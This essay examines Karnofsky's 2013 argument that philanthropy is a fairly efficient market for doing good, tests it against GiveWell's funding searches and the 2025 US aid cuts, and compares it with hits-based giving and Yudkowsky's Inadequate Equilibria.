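# Holden Karnofsky's "broad market efficiency" and when contrarian giving is warranted

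## What Karnofsky argued in 2013 and what GiveWell had found

Holden Karnofsky introduced the term "broad market efficiency" in 2013 to describe how thoroughly people already find and carry out the best opportunities to do good, profitable or not. If other people fund the best projects quickly, a project that looks excellent but has no backers probably has a flaw the donor has missed. A diligent donor can expect to find many good projects still unfunded if others are slow or careless.

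Karnofsky co-founded GiveWell, a charity evaluator that looks for the programmes that save or improve the most lives per dollar and directs donors' money to them. GiveWell (2026) reported directing $427 million in 2025 and expected to approach or pass $1 billion in 2026. It was far smaller in 2013. Karnofsky (2013) explained in *Update on GiveWell's Plans for 2013* that it was splitting its time between the kinds of charities it already recommended and research into new causes. GiveWell could not investigate every cause, so it needed some prior sense of where other funders were likely to have left gaps.

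Karnofsky borrowed that sense from finance. The efficient-market hypothesis holds that prices in a financial market already reflect the available information, because traders compete to find mispriced assets and trade until the error disappears. An outsider therefore has little hope of consistently beating the market. In *Broad market efficiency*, a post published on GiveWell's blog on 2 May 2013, Karnofsky argued that something similar happens with doing good, though the rewards often aren't financial. People do good for recognition, out of pride in doing their jobs well, or because they care about the result. Some also look for whatever seems neglected, as foundation staff had often told GiveWell. With enough people motivated in these ways, somebody will tend to take up a good opportunity even if nobody surveys the whole field to find the gaps.

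Karnofsky treated efficiency as a matter of degree, measured by how much talent and dedication someone needs to beat the market consistently. Only the very best players can do so in the most efficient markets, but a modest effort is enough in the least efficient ones. So the useful question about charity is how hard a donor must work to do better than existing donors, and the answer can vary by cause.

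### The evidence that moved him

When Karnofsky started GiveWell, he thought this market was inefficient. He believed someone would soon take any opportunity to do good while making a profit, but that charitable donors chased good stories. He therefore expected to find a great deal of unfunded work with a strong analytical case and no emotional pull. By 2013 he still held both views to a degree, but several observations had raised his estimate of the market's efficiency "substantially (though not overwhelmingly)".

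The weightiest evidence came from global health. In 2012 GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, looked for ways to fund more delivery of the best-proven interventions, mainly immunisation, salt iodisation and vitamin A supplements. GiveWell's *Trying (and failing) to find more funding gaps*, from March 2013, describes that search. Governments and international bodies already paid for much of the work. GAVI, the international vaccine alliance, had passed its fundraising target for 2011–2015 by June 2011, and Canada had recently granted about $150 million for vitamin A. A salt iodisation project in Ethiopia turned out to need something other than money. Other funders filled some gaps while GiveWell was still investigating them. The clearest exception was insecticide-treated bednets, which protect sleepers from malaria.

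One reader of that post questioned whether vaccines were adequately funded, since 15% of the world's children, and 23% of Africa's, were missing the recommended ones. Karnofsky agreed that logistics could absorb more money, and limited his claim to paying directly for delivery. The philosopher Nick Beckstead asked whether the pattern depended on how interventions were counted. If immunisation was a single intervention, alongside bednets, deworming, cash transfers and micronutrients, three of the five lacked money, but if each vaccine was counted separately, most interventions were well funded. Karnofsky replied that the evidence for deworming and cash transfers was much weaker than the evidence for nets. The generalisation therefore holds, but only for a short list of interventions. The list is short because evidence about effects on people's lives is difficult and expensive to collect, as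 GiveWell has said elsewhere.

Nobody knew why nets should be the exception. Karnofsky conjectured that donors cover whatever is cheap per person reached. Vitamin A costs well under a dollar per person and only young children need it, while nets cost more than a dollar per person per year and whole populations need them. Vaccines are also expensive per person, and he suspected that they had been short of money until the Gates Foundation campaigned for them.

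His other observations came from outside the delivery of health programmes. GiveWell's best guess at a promising but ignored area was meta-research, meaning work to improve how research is done. In 2012 it could not name a major foundation active in the area. When it looked more closely, it found several, most of them about as new to the area as GiveWell, and other funders who supported such projects as part of their interest in a particular scientific field. Karnofsky still thought meta-research was underfunded.

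People had also told GiveWell that nobody would fund protection against global catastrophes, because the scenarios sound far-fetched and donors may never see a result. Karnofsky gave two counterexamples. Funders were spending tens of millions of dollars on detecting asteroids, and the expected loss of life from impacts had fallen to a fairly low level. In biosecurity, the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation had closed its programme after US government spending on biodefence rose from about $50 million in 2000 to $1.09 billion in the 2010 budget. Sloan took some credit for the rise. Karnofsky did not find this claim compelling, and the anthrax letters of 2001 are an obvious alternative explanation. But the example supported his argument whatever the cause, because the government was now spending heavily on work that supposedly nobody would fund.

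The remaining two observations are less conclusive. GiveWell had struggled to find complete, immediately compelling proposals that lacked a funder, and Karnofsky thought a less efficient market would have produced some by then. But he also thought charities mostly write proposals after a funder shows interest. GiveWell therefore concluded in another post of the time that an area can be underfunded even when it has no projects ready to take money. If so, the lack of proposals is weak evidence for efficiency, since one would expect a neglected field to lack them too. Karnofsky had also met many programme officers, including some at the Gates, Hewlett and Open Society foundations, who struck him as well-informed, altruistic and fairly analytical, unlike the story-driven donors he had originally pictured. He admitted that the quality of their work was hard to judge.

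This evidence comes from one organisation, and confidentiality agreements kept many of the details private. It also leans towards projects that are easy to defend. Paul Christiano replied within days that philanthropists neglect whatever won't reliably look like a good idea in retrospect. His argument is summarised in *Market efficiency of philanthropy*, a reference entry on the discussion forum of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers. Ample money for vaccines cannot settle whether he is right, because buying vaccines is easy to defend afterwards.

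### What he concluded

Karnofsky said that good giving opportunities remained. He believed that people give a great deal of money, with very little thought, to causes far inferior to the best ones. He had also become more confident that strategic cause selection, choosing problems by comparing how much good money can do in each, was extremely rare among philanthropists and perhaps nonexistent. Even if other donors have already funded the best $10 million of work in a leading cause, the next $10 million there could still do far more good than money spent on a cause picked without reflection. A donor who raises the profile of an important cause may also lead people to start new projects in it.

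Karnofsky had given up hope of an easy way to tell whether a cause is neglected. A cause may be "wonky", his word for strong on analysis and weak as a story, or "wacky", meaning controversial or far-fetched. Neither quality guarantees that it lacks money, because one or two major funders with unusual tastes can take a field from underfunded to fully funded or beyond. The only way to find out is to investigate who works on it.

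A funder's estimate of efficiency then shapes its search for projects. A funder who thinks the market is very inefficient should hold out for projects that combine a strong record, strong people and a large upside, and drop any cause where such projects don't appear quickly. A funder who thinks it is very efficient should fall back on personal interests and experience, where they are most likely to know something other funders don't. Karnofsky's view was between these two. He expected large gains from choosing causes strategically, since some seemed extremely underfunded relative to others, but he also expected each cause to take long study, and he distrusted any project that looked too good to be true.

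Karnofsky also argued that efficiency leads to the "fungibility of good", meaning that progress on one problem often turns into progress on others. If a donor reduces the burden of malaria, other philanthropists who would have worked on malaria may move to something else. Even when cause X matters more than cause Y, money spent on Y has some value for X, because it frees other donors to shift. Those donors will move to the next most pressing problem only if they respond to need, so the effect is larger in a more efficient market. The more readily donors respond, the smaller the gap in value between causes, which is one reason to consider how much a donor can accomplish within a cause as well as how important the cause is. Another post on the GiveWell blog applies the same idea on a larger scale to help explain why the world has improved: as people grow richer and better informed, they take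 on problems that they previously could not have worked on or would have thought less urgent.

### Tomasik and Muehlhauser on the name

Brian Tomasik, an essayist on ethics and the reduction of suffering, commented two days after the post that its title could mislead. Casual readers might conclude that donors had taken the best causes already and that it didn't matter where one gave. He also doubted how much the evidence proved. Somebody in the world has probably looked into almost any topic one could name, and that does not mean they have studied it enough. The thing to establish is whether a cause has as much money as it can use well. (He added that the market should look less efficient to someone with unusual values, a point for the next section.)

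Karnofsky was not worried about the name, since he thought the phrase had no common or clear meaning. He restated the observation more strongly, saying that every promising cause GiveWell had looked into had major funders, not just people working on it. As far as GiveWell could tell, nobody had ever reviewed all causes systematically, so he inferred that some other force must be drawing people to promising, ignored causes. The same force might also draw them to causes that had some money but needed much more. It is fair to infer that the force exists, but this does not show how strong it is, and Karnofsky said that understanding its strength was what mattered for GiveWell's work. Tomasik's objection therefore still stands, because a force strong enough to bring a first large funder to every field may be far too weak to bring the tenth.

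Tomasik turned out to be right about the name. By August Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group concerned with advanced AI, was meeting people in effective altruism who believed Karnofsky had shown charity to be an efficient market. His post *How efficient is the charitable market?* (lukeprog, 2013) answered that Karnofsky had never said so and didn't believe it. Muehlhauser thought people were mixing up two standards. Beating the average donation is easy, because GiveWell's recommended charities achieve far more per dollar than a typical charity, and some charities had told GiveWell in its early days that no donor had ever asked them for evidence of results. Beating the Gates Foundation's work in global health had proved surprisingly hard. Muehlhauser also noted that people in finance sometimes use "broad market efficiency" to mean ordinary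 market efficiency.

### The 2025 aid cuts as a test

GiveWell's central finding in 2013 was that proven health programmes mostly had funding already. The US government was one of the largest funders of many of these programmes, and in early 2025 its funding nearly disappeared. Kenny and Collinson (2026), in *U.S. Foreign Assistance*, put the announced terminations at about 83% of all awards by the US Agency for International Development (USAID), a cut of around $13 billion. If the programmes had been well funded only because of US aid, the cuts should have immediately opened large funding gaps that were excellent opportunities for donors.

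The US aid cuts at first seemed to open funding gaps, but many of those gaps then closed. In *Making Cost-Effective Grants amid Uncertainty*, a podcast recorded in April 2025, GiveWell (2025) estimated that about 85% of malaria programming had resumed, including the interventions it rated highest. Its researchers had been rushing to assess a gap of tens of millions of dollars in malaria treatments when they suddenly heard that the shipments were moving. GiveWell had seen the same pattern in 2012. In *Taking Lessons from a Year of Aid Cuts into 2026*, GiveWell (2025) said that by December most US money for life-saving health programmes had returned for the year. GiveWell counted 25 grants as direct responses to the cuts, worth about $53 million of the year's $418 million.

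Teryn Mattox, GiveWell's director of research, explained in the December podcast why the sum was so small. The United States had been spending $12–15 billion a year on global health. If it had ranked programmes perfectly by lives saved per dollar, perhaps 5–10% of that money, or $600 million to $1.5 billion, would have met GiveWell's funding threshold. The actual ranking was far from perfect, with Thailand receiving about twenty times as much US malaria money per young child's death from the disease as Nigeria. When officials chose which programmes to keep, they mostly chose those GiveWell would have kept, such as malaria drugs for clinics.

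This partly supports the 2013 finding, because the people who decided on the cuts, or on reversing them, did treat proven life-saving work as a priority. But the money came back through the courts, earlier appropriations by Congress and decisions inside one government, whereas Karnofsky described many independent people drawn to whatever is neglected. Other donors did not reliably replace the American money that was not restored. GiveWell's *Help Us Respond to an Uncertain Future for Global Health* (2025) reports that 4.4 million bednets GiveWell had paid for in December 2024 had no funding for their distribution in Ituri province in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. GiveWell paid for the distribution too, and expected the campaign as a whole to avert 5,700 deaths. Family planning programmes lost almost all their US funding.

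The cuts also exposed a drawback of relying on other funders. GiveWell had done little work on HIV because the United States spent about $6 billion a year on it and the field seemed "more or less covered". When that money became uncertain, GiveWell had neither the research nor the contacts to tell which HIV programmes needed help. In malaria it had both, and could guarantee funds in time for the rainy season. Even there, GiveWell's *Growing Needs, Shrinking Aid* described a substantial risk of filling gaps that another funder would have filled.

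There can be few funding opportunities above GiveWell's threshold even when aid cuts cause a very large number of deaths. Kenny and Sandefur (2025), in *Update on Lives Lost from USAID Cuts*, estimated that the fall in US spending may have caused between 500,000 and 1,000,000 deaths. Most of the old budget fell below the threshold but still saved lives, at a higher cost per life. The recovery is not secure either. Common Dreams' *Health Aid Cuts in Secret Trump Deals Will Inflict 'Preventable' Death, Disease* (2026) covered a report that the administration was underspending global health funds by billions of dollars, although Congress had kept the budget roughly constant.

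The exception of 2013 has since grown very large. *Closing the malaria gap* (Against Malaria Foundation, 2026) estimates that the charity could use $4–5 billion in new money over six years, mostly for bednets, though a charity has an interest in a high figure. Vaccines seemed well funded in 2013, but donors have an opening again now that there is a malaria vaccine, for which Gavi (2026) announced up to $214 million from GiveWell. *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028* (Reid, 30 November 2026) brought one funder's pledges to GiveWell's recommendations to $4.5 billion over three years, and Reid still expected GiveWell to find far more highly cost-effective work than it could pay for. That is hard to reconcile with the view that proven interventions mostly have the money they need. Other funders still affect how much a grant adds. For example, *Announcing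 Our Largest Grant to Date* (GiveWell, August 2026) describes $276 million for 92 million nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and GiveWell estimates that half of those nets would have reached people without the grant.

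## When an apparent gap is a reason to give

By 2013 Karnofsky thought a donor had to investigate who works on a cause before calling it neglected. In early 2014 he argued that how far to trust the result depends on what the donor already knows. He was writing in an email exchange with Muehlhauser and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had co-founded Muehlhauser's organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Karnofsky wrote that his idea of broad market efficiency "includes the observer as a parameter". In his view, markets are usually close to perfectly efficient for someone who knows nothing about them, and often close to 0% efficient for the world's leading expert.

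So the same unfunded project can be worth funding for one donor but not for another. Karnofsky's example of an ignorant observer was a finance or software professional with two hours a year to decide where to donate. That is too little time to tell a neglected idea from a bad one, so this person does better with a charity that others have studied closely, such as the bednet charity GiveWell recommends. Karnofsky compared this donor to a dentist who knows nothing about Africa but wants to spend next week on whatever work would help Africa most. He would probably tell the dentist to spend the week on dentistry.

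A specialist who has worked in a field for years, and has seen which approaches failed there, can reasonably conclude that everyone else has overlooked something, but this advantage does not carry over to other fields. Yudkowsky worried that this kind of humility leads to inaction, and cited his own mistake as a warning. In 2009 he suspected that economists' plans for ending the recession would achieve nothing. By 2014 he believed that if officials had shared his doubts and given up, there would have been another Great Depression. Karnofsky replied that the Federal Reserve was the institution best placed to act and should have acted, but that if Yudkowsky had been given control of it in 2009, he should have handed it straight back to its chairman, Ben Bernanke.

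Yudkowsky found this much more reasonable than the view he had thought Karnofsky held, but he still believed that better options than bednets were easy to find. He wrote that even if he had never heard of MIRI, he would have looked beyond bednets, perhaps to nanotechnology, an unconventional fusion reactor or special economic zones. Karnofsky also expected the best giving opportunity to look more like MIRI or a charter city (a new city with its own laws) than like a bednet charity. But he didn't know which project of that kind it was, and he thought bednets beat a random guess. Both men thought an excellent project existed, but they disagreed about whether a lightly informed donor could identify it.

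A donor can also become better informed before giving. In *Paul Christiano on cause prioritization*, an interview with Stafforini, Christiano said he wouldn't be surprised if his best-guess charity ten years later did several times as much good as his current one. He therefore favoured funding research and making grants that teach donors something. But while a donor waits, other careful donors may take the best opportunities. Christiano considered this a fairly compelling reason to give sooner, but he thought people overestimate how quickly giving by careful donors grows. If its share of all philanthropy began at 0.1% and grew by 20% a year, it would reach 100% within about 40 years, so growth that fast cannot last.

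### Two ways a gap can mislead

A donor who finds nobody funding an attractive idea may have missed the people who are. Karnofsky said this had happened to him repeatedly. He would refine what seemed an awesome idea, talk to more people, and eventually discover that well-placed people were already working on a smarter version. They were hard to find because they described it in completely different language. His examples included paying for aid by results, research on reproducibility, asteroid risk, and the mismatch between the diseases that get the most money from the US National Institutes of Health and those that do the most harm. Often only a few people were working on the problem and the world was ignoring them, so it was far from solved. But he would have been wrong to start a new organisation based on his original idea.

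Karnofsky argued that finding nobody at work on a problem after a superficial look is poor evidence of a gap that needs filling. He did not claim that money flows to problems in proportion to their importance.

The gap may also be real, but others may have left it for good reasons. Karnofsky described both dangers in *Hits-based giving*, a 2016 essay for Open Philanthropy, the funder that grew out of GiveWell under him. A funder that backs whatever looks exciting, without understanding it deeply, will often duplicate other funders' work. If it backs only the exciting projects that nobody else supports, it will tend to pick ones that others examined and turned down.

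An example with invented numbers illustrates how much each danger matters. Suppose that 20 of every 100 attractive ideas have no funder, and that a quick search misses existing funders half the time. A donor who searches quickly will find no funder for 60 ideas, made up of the 20 unfunded ones and 40 of the 80 funded ones, so only 33% of the apparent gaps are real. If a careful search misses existing funders 5% of the time, the donor will find no funder for the 20 unfunded ideas and 4 funded ones, so 83% of the apparent gaps are real. But if half of the real gaps exist for good reasons, only 10 of those 24 apparent gaps, or about 42%, are worth filling.

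Searching harder cannot raise that figure above 50% in this example, because even a perfect search would leave ten good ideas mixed with ten flawed ones. To separate them, the donor has to understand the subject well enough to judge why no one else has funded each idea. The result also depends on the starting figure of 20%, which the donor would base on an estimate of broad market efficiency. If only 5 ideas in 100 lack a funder, a gap found by the same careful search has about a 51% chance of being real and a 26% chance of being worth filling. Odds like these can still justify a grant if success would do enough good.

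Christiano suggested to Stafforini a way to tell a neglected problem from one that is too hard. High-quality research comparing the long-run effects of different ways of doing good seemed rare, and he leaned towards thinking that few people had tried to do it. If many had, he would have expected to see public discussion of failed attempts, and he saw very little. He could also explain the lack of money without assuming the problem was hopeless, since only donors who look far ahead and have no favourite cause would be likely to fund such research. Looking for public discussion of failures works better for research than for grantmaking, because academics sometimes write about what didn't work, but a foundation that rejects a proposal seldom publishes its reasons. A donor may have to ask for them.

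### Why a good opportunity can stay unfunded

A gap is more likely to be worth filling if the donor can explain it without assuming a flaw in the project. One such explanation is that the donor has unusual values. Tomasik pointed out in a comment on the 2013 GiveWell blog post that charity has no common unit of good, whereas investors all measure returns in money. People who disagree about abortion or gun control may regard each other's causes as harmful. Few people care nearly as much about the suffering of insects as about that of large animals, so someone who does should expect to find opportunities that others have passed over.

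Karnofsky agreed but also saw a warning in this. People do not have perfectly reliable insight into their own values. If a donor sees extremely promising and totally ignored opportunities, and the only explanation is that the donor's values differ extremely from everyone else's, the donor has some reason to doubt those values, though "not an overwhelming reason". Tomasik first took this to mean caring about how other people feel, but Karnofsky explained that he meant treating their disagreement as evidence. Tomasik then said that how strong this evidence is depends on whether other people are aiming at the same target. Disagreement is weak evidence if values are detailed and close to random, and stronger evidence if careful people tend to converge. Which of these is true depends on what moral values are, and a survey of funders cannot settle that.

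Differences in values explain only part of the inefficiency. Muehlhauser, writing as lukeprog, noted that even donors who agree to count years of healthy life can easily buy more of them through the Against Malaria Foundation than through the Make-A-Wish Foundation. Unusual values also change which gaps a donor should prefer. Funding a project that would also appeal to ordinary donors may free their money for things the unusual donor cares about less. Christiano thought this crowding out was worst for people with idiosyncratic interests, such as an unusually strong concern for the far future. But he added that many projects would never get support from anyone without that concern, so funding them displaces nobody.

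Funders may also avoid work that could look foolish in retrospect, as Christiano argued in *The efficiency of modern philanthropy* (2013). *Hits-based giving* compares two $1 million grants. One will certainly prevent 500 deaths, while the other has a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 and a 90% chance of achieving nothing. The expected number of deaths prevented is the same, but a programme officer who chooses the uncertain grant will probably have no result to show. That would still be true if success meant preventing 8,000 deaths. If employers and the public judge each grant by its result, officers will prefer the certain one even when it does less good on average. Christiano's explanation therefore applies most strongly to funders who must answer for single grants, and less to donors who are judged on a whole portfolio or not at all.

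A project can also go unfunded because the case for it is hard to explain. Open Philanthropy gave its work on macroeconomic stabilisation policy as an example. The subject is enormously important, but outsiders find it so esoteric that certain approaches, especially those concerned with politics rather than economic research, get little support. Karnofsky feared that his staff would avoid such grants if they had to think about the public write-up while deciding, so he had them decide first, and other staff wrote the public version afterwards.

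Controversy can have the same effect. In the 1950s the philanthropist Katharine McCormick became the sole funder of crucial early research on the contraceptive pill. Karnofsky believed that government and other funders had neglected the research because birth control was so controversial. Many people later accepted the pill, and McCormick's money had achieved a lot because so few others would fund the work. However, someone attached to a bad idea can give any of these explanations too, and nearly every rejected project has a supporter who can say that it was too unusual or too hard to explain.

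### The rules of hits-based giving

In *Hits-based giving*, Karnofsky tried to explain how a funder could act against the consensus without fooling itself. He suspected that a few enormous successes account for much of the good philanthropy does, so a funder should accept many failures to get them, including grants that are more than 90% likely to fail. His evidence was a handful of famous cases, including the pill and the Rockefeller Foundation's farm research, which led to the Green Revolution. He acknowledged that these donors might be a lucky few, but replied that even before they succeeded, they would have been on fairly short lists of prominent philanthropists interested in their issues. That limits how many unsuccessful donors could have been forgotten, but it doesn't show how many failed grants the successful donors made.

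According to the essay, Open Philanthropy does not defer to experts, because a funder that follows expert opinion will tend to fund areas that already have money. But it would be a bad sign if nobody with deep experience with an issue agreed with its view. Where experts are divided, its staff try to learn enough to judge the arguments and then side with some of the experts.

That takes deep understanding, and Karnofsky could not understand every cause deeply himself. His solution was to hire people who could become as well-informed as anyone in their field, or to build trust with people who already were, and let them largely set the strategy. This puts his remark about observers into practice, since a project's prospects depend on who has judged it. These people also need to know the other funders, because when a project seems a natural fit for another funder, a grant may only provide money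 the project would have received later anyway, or pay for something that funder had good reason to decline.

Karnofsky admitted that relying on trusted people has a drawback. His staff were often friends with the advisers and grantees in their field, and he lived with people who shared his interests. Decision-makers had to know about such connections, and staff had to look for the best counter-arguments. He accepted the remaining risk because a funder that ruled out friends' ideas might miss its best grants. These ties are a serious weakness in a method for finding real gaps, because if the people who vouch for a project all learned their views from one another, their agreement is little better evidence than one person's opinion.

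Later in 2016 Karnofsky relaxed one of his standards by requiring less proof that people were ignoring an idea rather than rejecting it. Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* explains that he used to take a lack of expert support as a sign that experts had strong objections that they hadn't stated. The history of the AI safety debate persuaded him that experts sometimes haven't engaged with a question at all. In the invented example, this change amounts to lowering the share of real gaps that exist for good reasons. If that share is a quarter instead of a half, 15 of the 24 apparent gaps are worth filling. He still refused to bet on ideas he had not investigated thoroughly and defended giving to GiveWell's top charities for people with very little time.

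The last of the 2016 rules tells a funder to be wary of any opportunity that fits conventional wisdom, expert consensus or a wealthy interest group, because such an idea has probably attracted money already. This is compatible with Karnofsky's 2013 warning that "wonky" and "wacky" causes are not necessarily neglected. Suppose that 10% of conventional ideas lack a funder and 40% of odd ones do. Oddity is then a useful clue, but most odd ideas still have funders, as Karnofsky found that asteroids did. The rule helps a funder decide where to look, but the funder must still do the legwork that Karnofsky called for in 2013. The rule also has exceptions, such as bednets, which have strong evidence and wide approval but are still short of money.

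### The 2025 restatement

On 18 November 2025, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) published a new version of the essay, *Hits-Based Giving*. It keeps the main argument and puts part of it more strongly, describing higher-risk opportunities as "structurally neglected". The rules for choosing among them are stricter than before. Grantees need clear goals, and Coefficient Giving turns down projects if it isn't sure what success would look like. It looks for people with strong track records and has staff forecast each grant's odds of success so it can check their judgement later. It suspects that its estimates are more often too optimistic than too pessimistic, which can be a practical reason to choose the safer grant. Karnofsky wrote in 2016 that much of the best philanthropy is likely to fail, but Coefficient Giving now expects many grants to perform about as well as predicted.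 The new version leaves out his discussion of friendships and echo chambers.

Coefficient Giving cites three successes, each of which had been short of money for a different reason. The biochemist David Baker was already a leader in protein design, but he struggled to attract sustained funding for his plan to use machine learning because the methods were unproven. Grants from 2017 helped his lab build tools that contributed to his 2024 Nobel Prize. Coefficient Giving was also the first major funder of the "Yes In My Backyard" movement, which campaigns for more housing. Local opposition had repeatedly defeated earlier reforms, and many progressives thought looser zoning would displace poorer residents. The movement has since won major reforms in California and New York City.

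The third case involved values that few donors shared. Philanthropists had largely ignored farm animals when the funder began working on them in 2016, and the largest advocacy groups had budgets of only a few million dollars a year. Campaigns the funder supported won commitments from more than 2,700 companies to stop using eggs from caged hens, and it estimates that these commitments improve the lives of over 250 million birds a year. Someone who gives those birds little moral weight would consider this a much smaller success.

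The failures receive less detail. Work on gene drives, which spread a chosen gene through a wild population and might help control malaria, has advanced the science but hasn't yet saved lives. After COVID-19, the funder supported advocacy for better pandemic preparedness, but the government never authorised most of the proposed spending. Many science grants funded research that was completed but didn't materially advance the field, and other projects stalled.

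Coefficient Giving chose these examples itself and does not report how many grants failed or how much they cost. The successes show that a funder can find real gaps by betting against the consensus. To tell whether the strategy beats safer giving, we would need results for every grant in the portfolio and an estimate of what would have happened without the money. Baker, for instance, was prominent enough that another funder might eventually have paid for the work.

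## How Yudkowsky's Inadequate Equilibria answers the same question

Karnofsky looked for gaps by finding out who was already working on a problem. In *Inadequate Equilibria*, a short book published in November 2017, Yudkowsky instead asks what the people in a system are competing for and infers what they will leave undone. One of his opening questions is where GiveWell should expect to find neglected ways of helping people. Karnofsky and Yudkowsky (2014) had already argued by email about giving, but the first six chapters of the book do not cite Karnofsky's 2013 post. Both men borrowed from the same theory of financial markets, so the resemblance between their ideas is weak evidence that one influenced the other.

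In Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2017), the psychiatrist Scott Alexander described *Inadequate Equilibria* as above all a work of theodicy, the part of theology that tries to explain how a good God could allow evil. Yudkowsky tries to explain how people competing to seize opportunities can leave so many good ones untouched. He answers that people do compete very hard, but often for something other than the result an outsider cares about.

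### Efficient, inexploitable and adequate

Yudkowsky calls a price efficient if you cannot predict its average movement. Suppose you think a stock has a 30% chance of rising by $10, a 20% chance of falling by $15 and a 50% chance of not moving. A rise is more likely than a fall, but the average change is 0.3 × $10 − 0.2 × $15 = $0, so you can't expect to profit by buying. His best example of efficiency is the price of one large company's shares relative to another's over the next few months. Trading firms pay physics PhDs a great deal to find errors in these prices, and they soon learn whether they were right. Like Karnofsky, Yudkowsky defines efficiency relative to an observer, since a company insider may be able to predict a price that you can't.

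A price can also be badly wrong without giving anyone a way to profit. A trader who thinks a share is overpriced can sell it short, which means borrowing it, selling it and buying it back after the price falls. Nobody can do this with a house. Yudkowsky imagines a town with 10,000 houses for sale, 20,000 naive buyers who think prices can only rise, and 10,000 hedge fund managers who expect a fall. The naive buyers bid against one another until half of them drop out. The managers can refuse to buy, but they can't push the price down. An underpriced house would sell at once, because any manager could buy it. Yudkowsky calls this market inexploitable because you cannot knowably gain much more money from it than your competitors do, even though its prices are inefficient.

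Small barriers can keep traders from correcting a wrong price. During the 2016 US presidential election, one prediction market gave Hillary Clinton a 60% chance of winning while a larger one gave her 80%. Yudkowsky looked into buying the cheaper shares and found that after fees, taxes and an $850 limit on the bet, he could expect to make little more than $30. Without those barriers, other traders would already have closed the gap.

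Adequacy is about results that people may want without competing for them. Yudkowsky calls part of society adequate at saving 10,000 lives for $100,000 if somebody has already taken every obvious opportunity to save lives at that price, and inadequate at that rate if a clearly visible one remains. A claim of inadequacy therefore has to specify both a result and a cost, while a claim about exploitability has to specify only the resource people are competing for. A medical system can miss cheap ways to save lives and still be so competitive that a newcomer with a better treatment gains neither money nor fame.

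One reader applied the distinction to charities. Someone who starts an unusually cost-effective charity can expect to do more good per dollar than most other charities, but should not expect to raise more money, because charities already compete for donations. The founder may still do more good in total, since the total is the money raised multiplied by the good done per dollar.

### How a valuable project stays undone

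Yudkowsky uses a toy model of academia to explain how a whole field can miss an obvious opportunity. Every project needs one willing researcher and one willing grantmaker. Researchers want citations, and somebody is almost certain to take up any clearly visible project that yields at least 2 citations per workday, such as 40 days of work for 80 citations. The average paper may yield far fewer.

Suppose benevolent grantmakers will pay for anything that buys a quality-adjusted life year (QALY), equivalent to one year in full health, for $100 or less. A project worth 1,000 QALYs per dollar still goes undone if it would bring researchers too few citations. But because the money is already available, a single researcher who cares more about QALYs than citations can take it on. A second such researcher will take the next-best project, at perhaps 500 QALYs per dollar, and each additional one improves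 the field further.

The outcome is very different if grantmakers want prestige. Yudkowsky measures prestige in "microHawkings" and supposes that some grantmaker will always pay $50,000 to be associated with Stephen Hawking, or one dollar for every 20 microHawkings. If a project is worth 100 QALYs per dollar but brings neither citations nor prestige, an altruistic researcher probably can't find a grantmaker to fund it, and an altruistic grantmaker probably can't find a qualified researcher to do it. Yudkowsky admits that the argument is incomplete, because academia is much worse at matching researchers with funders than a stock market is at matching buyers with sellers, which should leave even more good projects undone.

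Karnofsky observed in 2013 that one or two major funders with unusual tastes can close a gap. Neither author compares that remark with this model, but under the model one funder is enough if money is the only thing missing. Katharine McCormick could rescue research on the contraceptive pill because scientists were already willing to do it. If nobody can build a career in a field, the same money will attract few good applicants, and the funder may also have to pay for training and stable jobs. So a donor who finds an unfunded field should ask who would do the work if the money arrived.

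Very rich funders may be able to supply several missing parts themselves. Yudkowsky writes that individuals who aren't billionaires usually can't fix grossly inadequate systems. Karnofsky was advising a foundation with billionaire founders, so his remark may have been truer for them than for most donors.

Yudkowsky's longest real example is about babies who have to be fed through a vein. The standard American formula took all its fat from soybean oil, and many babies on it suffered liver damage. In one trial, 4 of 42 babies who switched to fish oil after such damage died or needed a liver transplant, compared with 18 of 49 on soybean oil. Yet in 2012 only one US hospital could provide a correctly balanced formula, and selling that formula across state lines was illegal.

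Yudkowsky advised donors against rushing to fund a larger trial, because it would fix only one of the faults. Doctors might never hear of the result, and those who used an unapproved formula could lose their jobs. Hospitals had little reason to improve because most did not publish their death rates. He groups such faults into three kinds. In the first, decision-makers gain little by helping the people affected. In the second, they can't tell whom to trust among the many people demanding their attention. The third and most stubborn kind is a bad Nash equilibrium, in which nobody can do better by changing their behaviour alone, even though everyone could do better by changing together.

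### Incentives first, then a cheap check

Analyzing incentives gives only a first guess. Yudkowsky tested one such guess on his wife's seasonal affective disorder, a depression that returns each winter. The standard treatment, sitting in front of a bright lightbox, had failed, but a winter trip to sunny Chile had worked. He wondered whether much more light at home would also work.

A sceptic could object that if brighter light treated seasonal affective disorder, somebody would already be selling it. By Yudkowsky's rough figures, about 3% of Americans, or 9 million people, might benefit at a cost of around $1,000 each, and many could afford it. He thought this argument was too weak to rule the treatment out, because researchers earn little reward for trying odd treatments. So he searched online for a couple of hours, found nothing, and hung about 130 LED bulbs around the home for roughly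 $600. He first tried cheap bulbs from Hong Kong, but they were dim, so he accepted that the more expensive American ones were worth the price. Later he bought a used $6 book on the disorder and found no sign that anyone had tested brighter light. He still thought there was close to a 50% chance that some researcher had.

His wife's symptoms mostly went away in the winter of 2015 and partly went away in 2016, when she spent more time under fewer lights. She was one patient, with no comparison group, and Yudkowsky said he would be moderately surprised if the treatment worked reliably. A reader also pointed out that somebody had tried the idea and written about it online before Yudkowsky searched. Karnofsky had much the same experience with his own ideas, and his advice to talk to people in the field might have uncovered the earlier attempt. But Yudkowsky needed less certainty than a donor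 does, because the experiment cost little, he could see the result for himself, and it didn't matter to his wife whether someone else had thought of it first.

Yudkowsky did not try to persuade researchers to study the lights. He expected that if they had left such an obvious experiment undone, some obstacle deeper than nobody having thought of it stood in the way. A flaw in a system may therefore let you solve a problem in your own home but not for everyone.

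Almost every system has some bad incentives, so anyone looking for inadequacy will always find a reason to allege it. Yudkowsky warns against concluding from one fault that a whole system is inadequate. The financial system has many faults, yet you can't double your money by trading the shares of large companies. In *Living in an Inadequate World*, Yudkowsky (2017) shows how to test a cynical explanation, such as the claim that babies were dying of liver damage because their parents didn't care. If that were true, few parents would have made extraordinary efforts to save their babies, but some drove for hours every month to buy the fish-oil formula in Boston.

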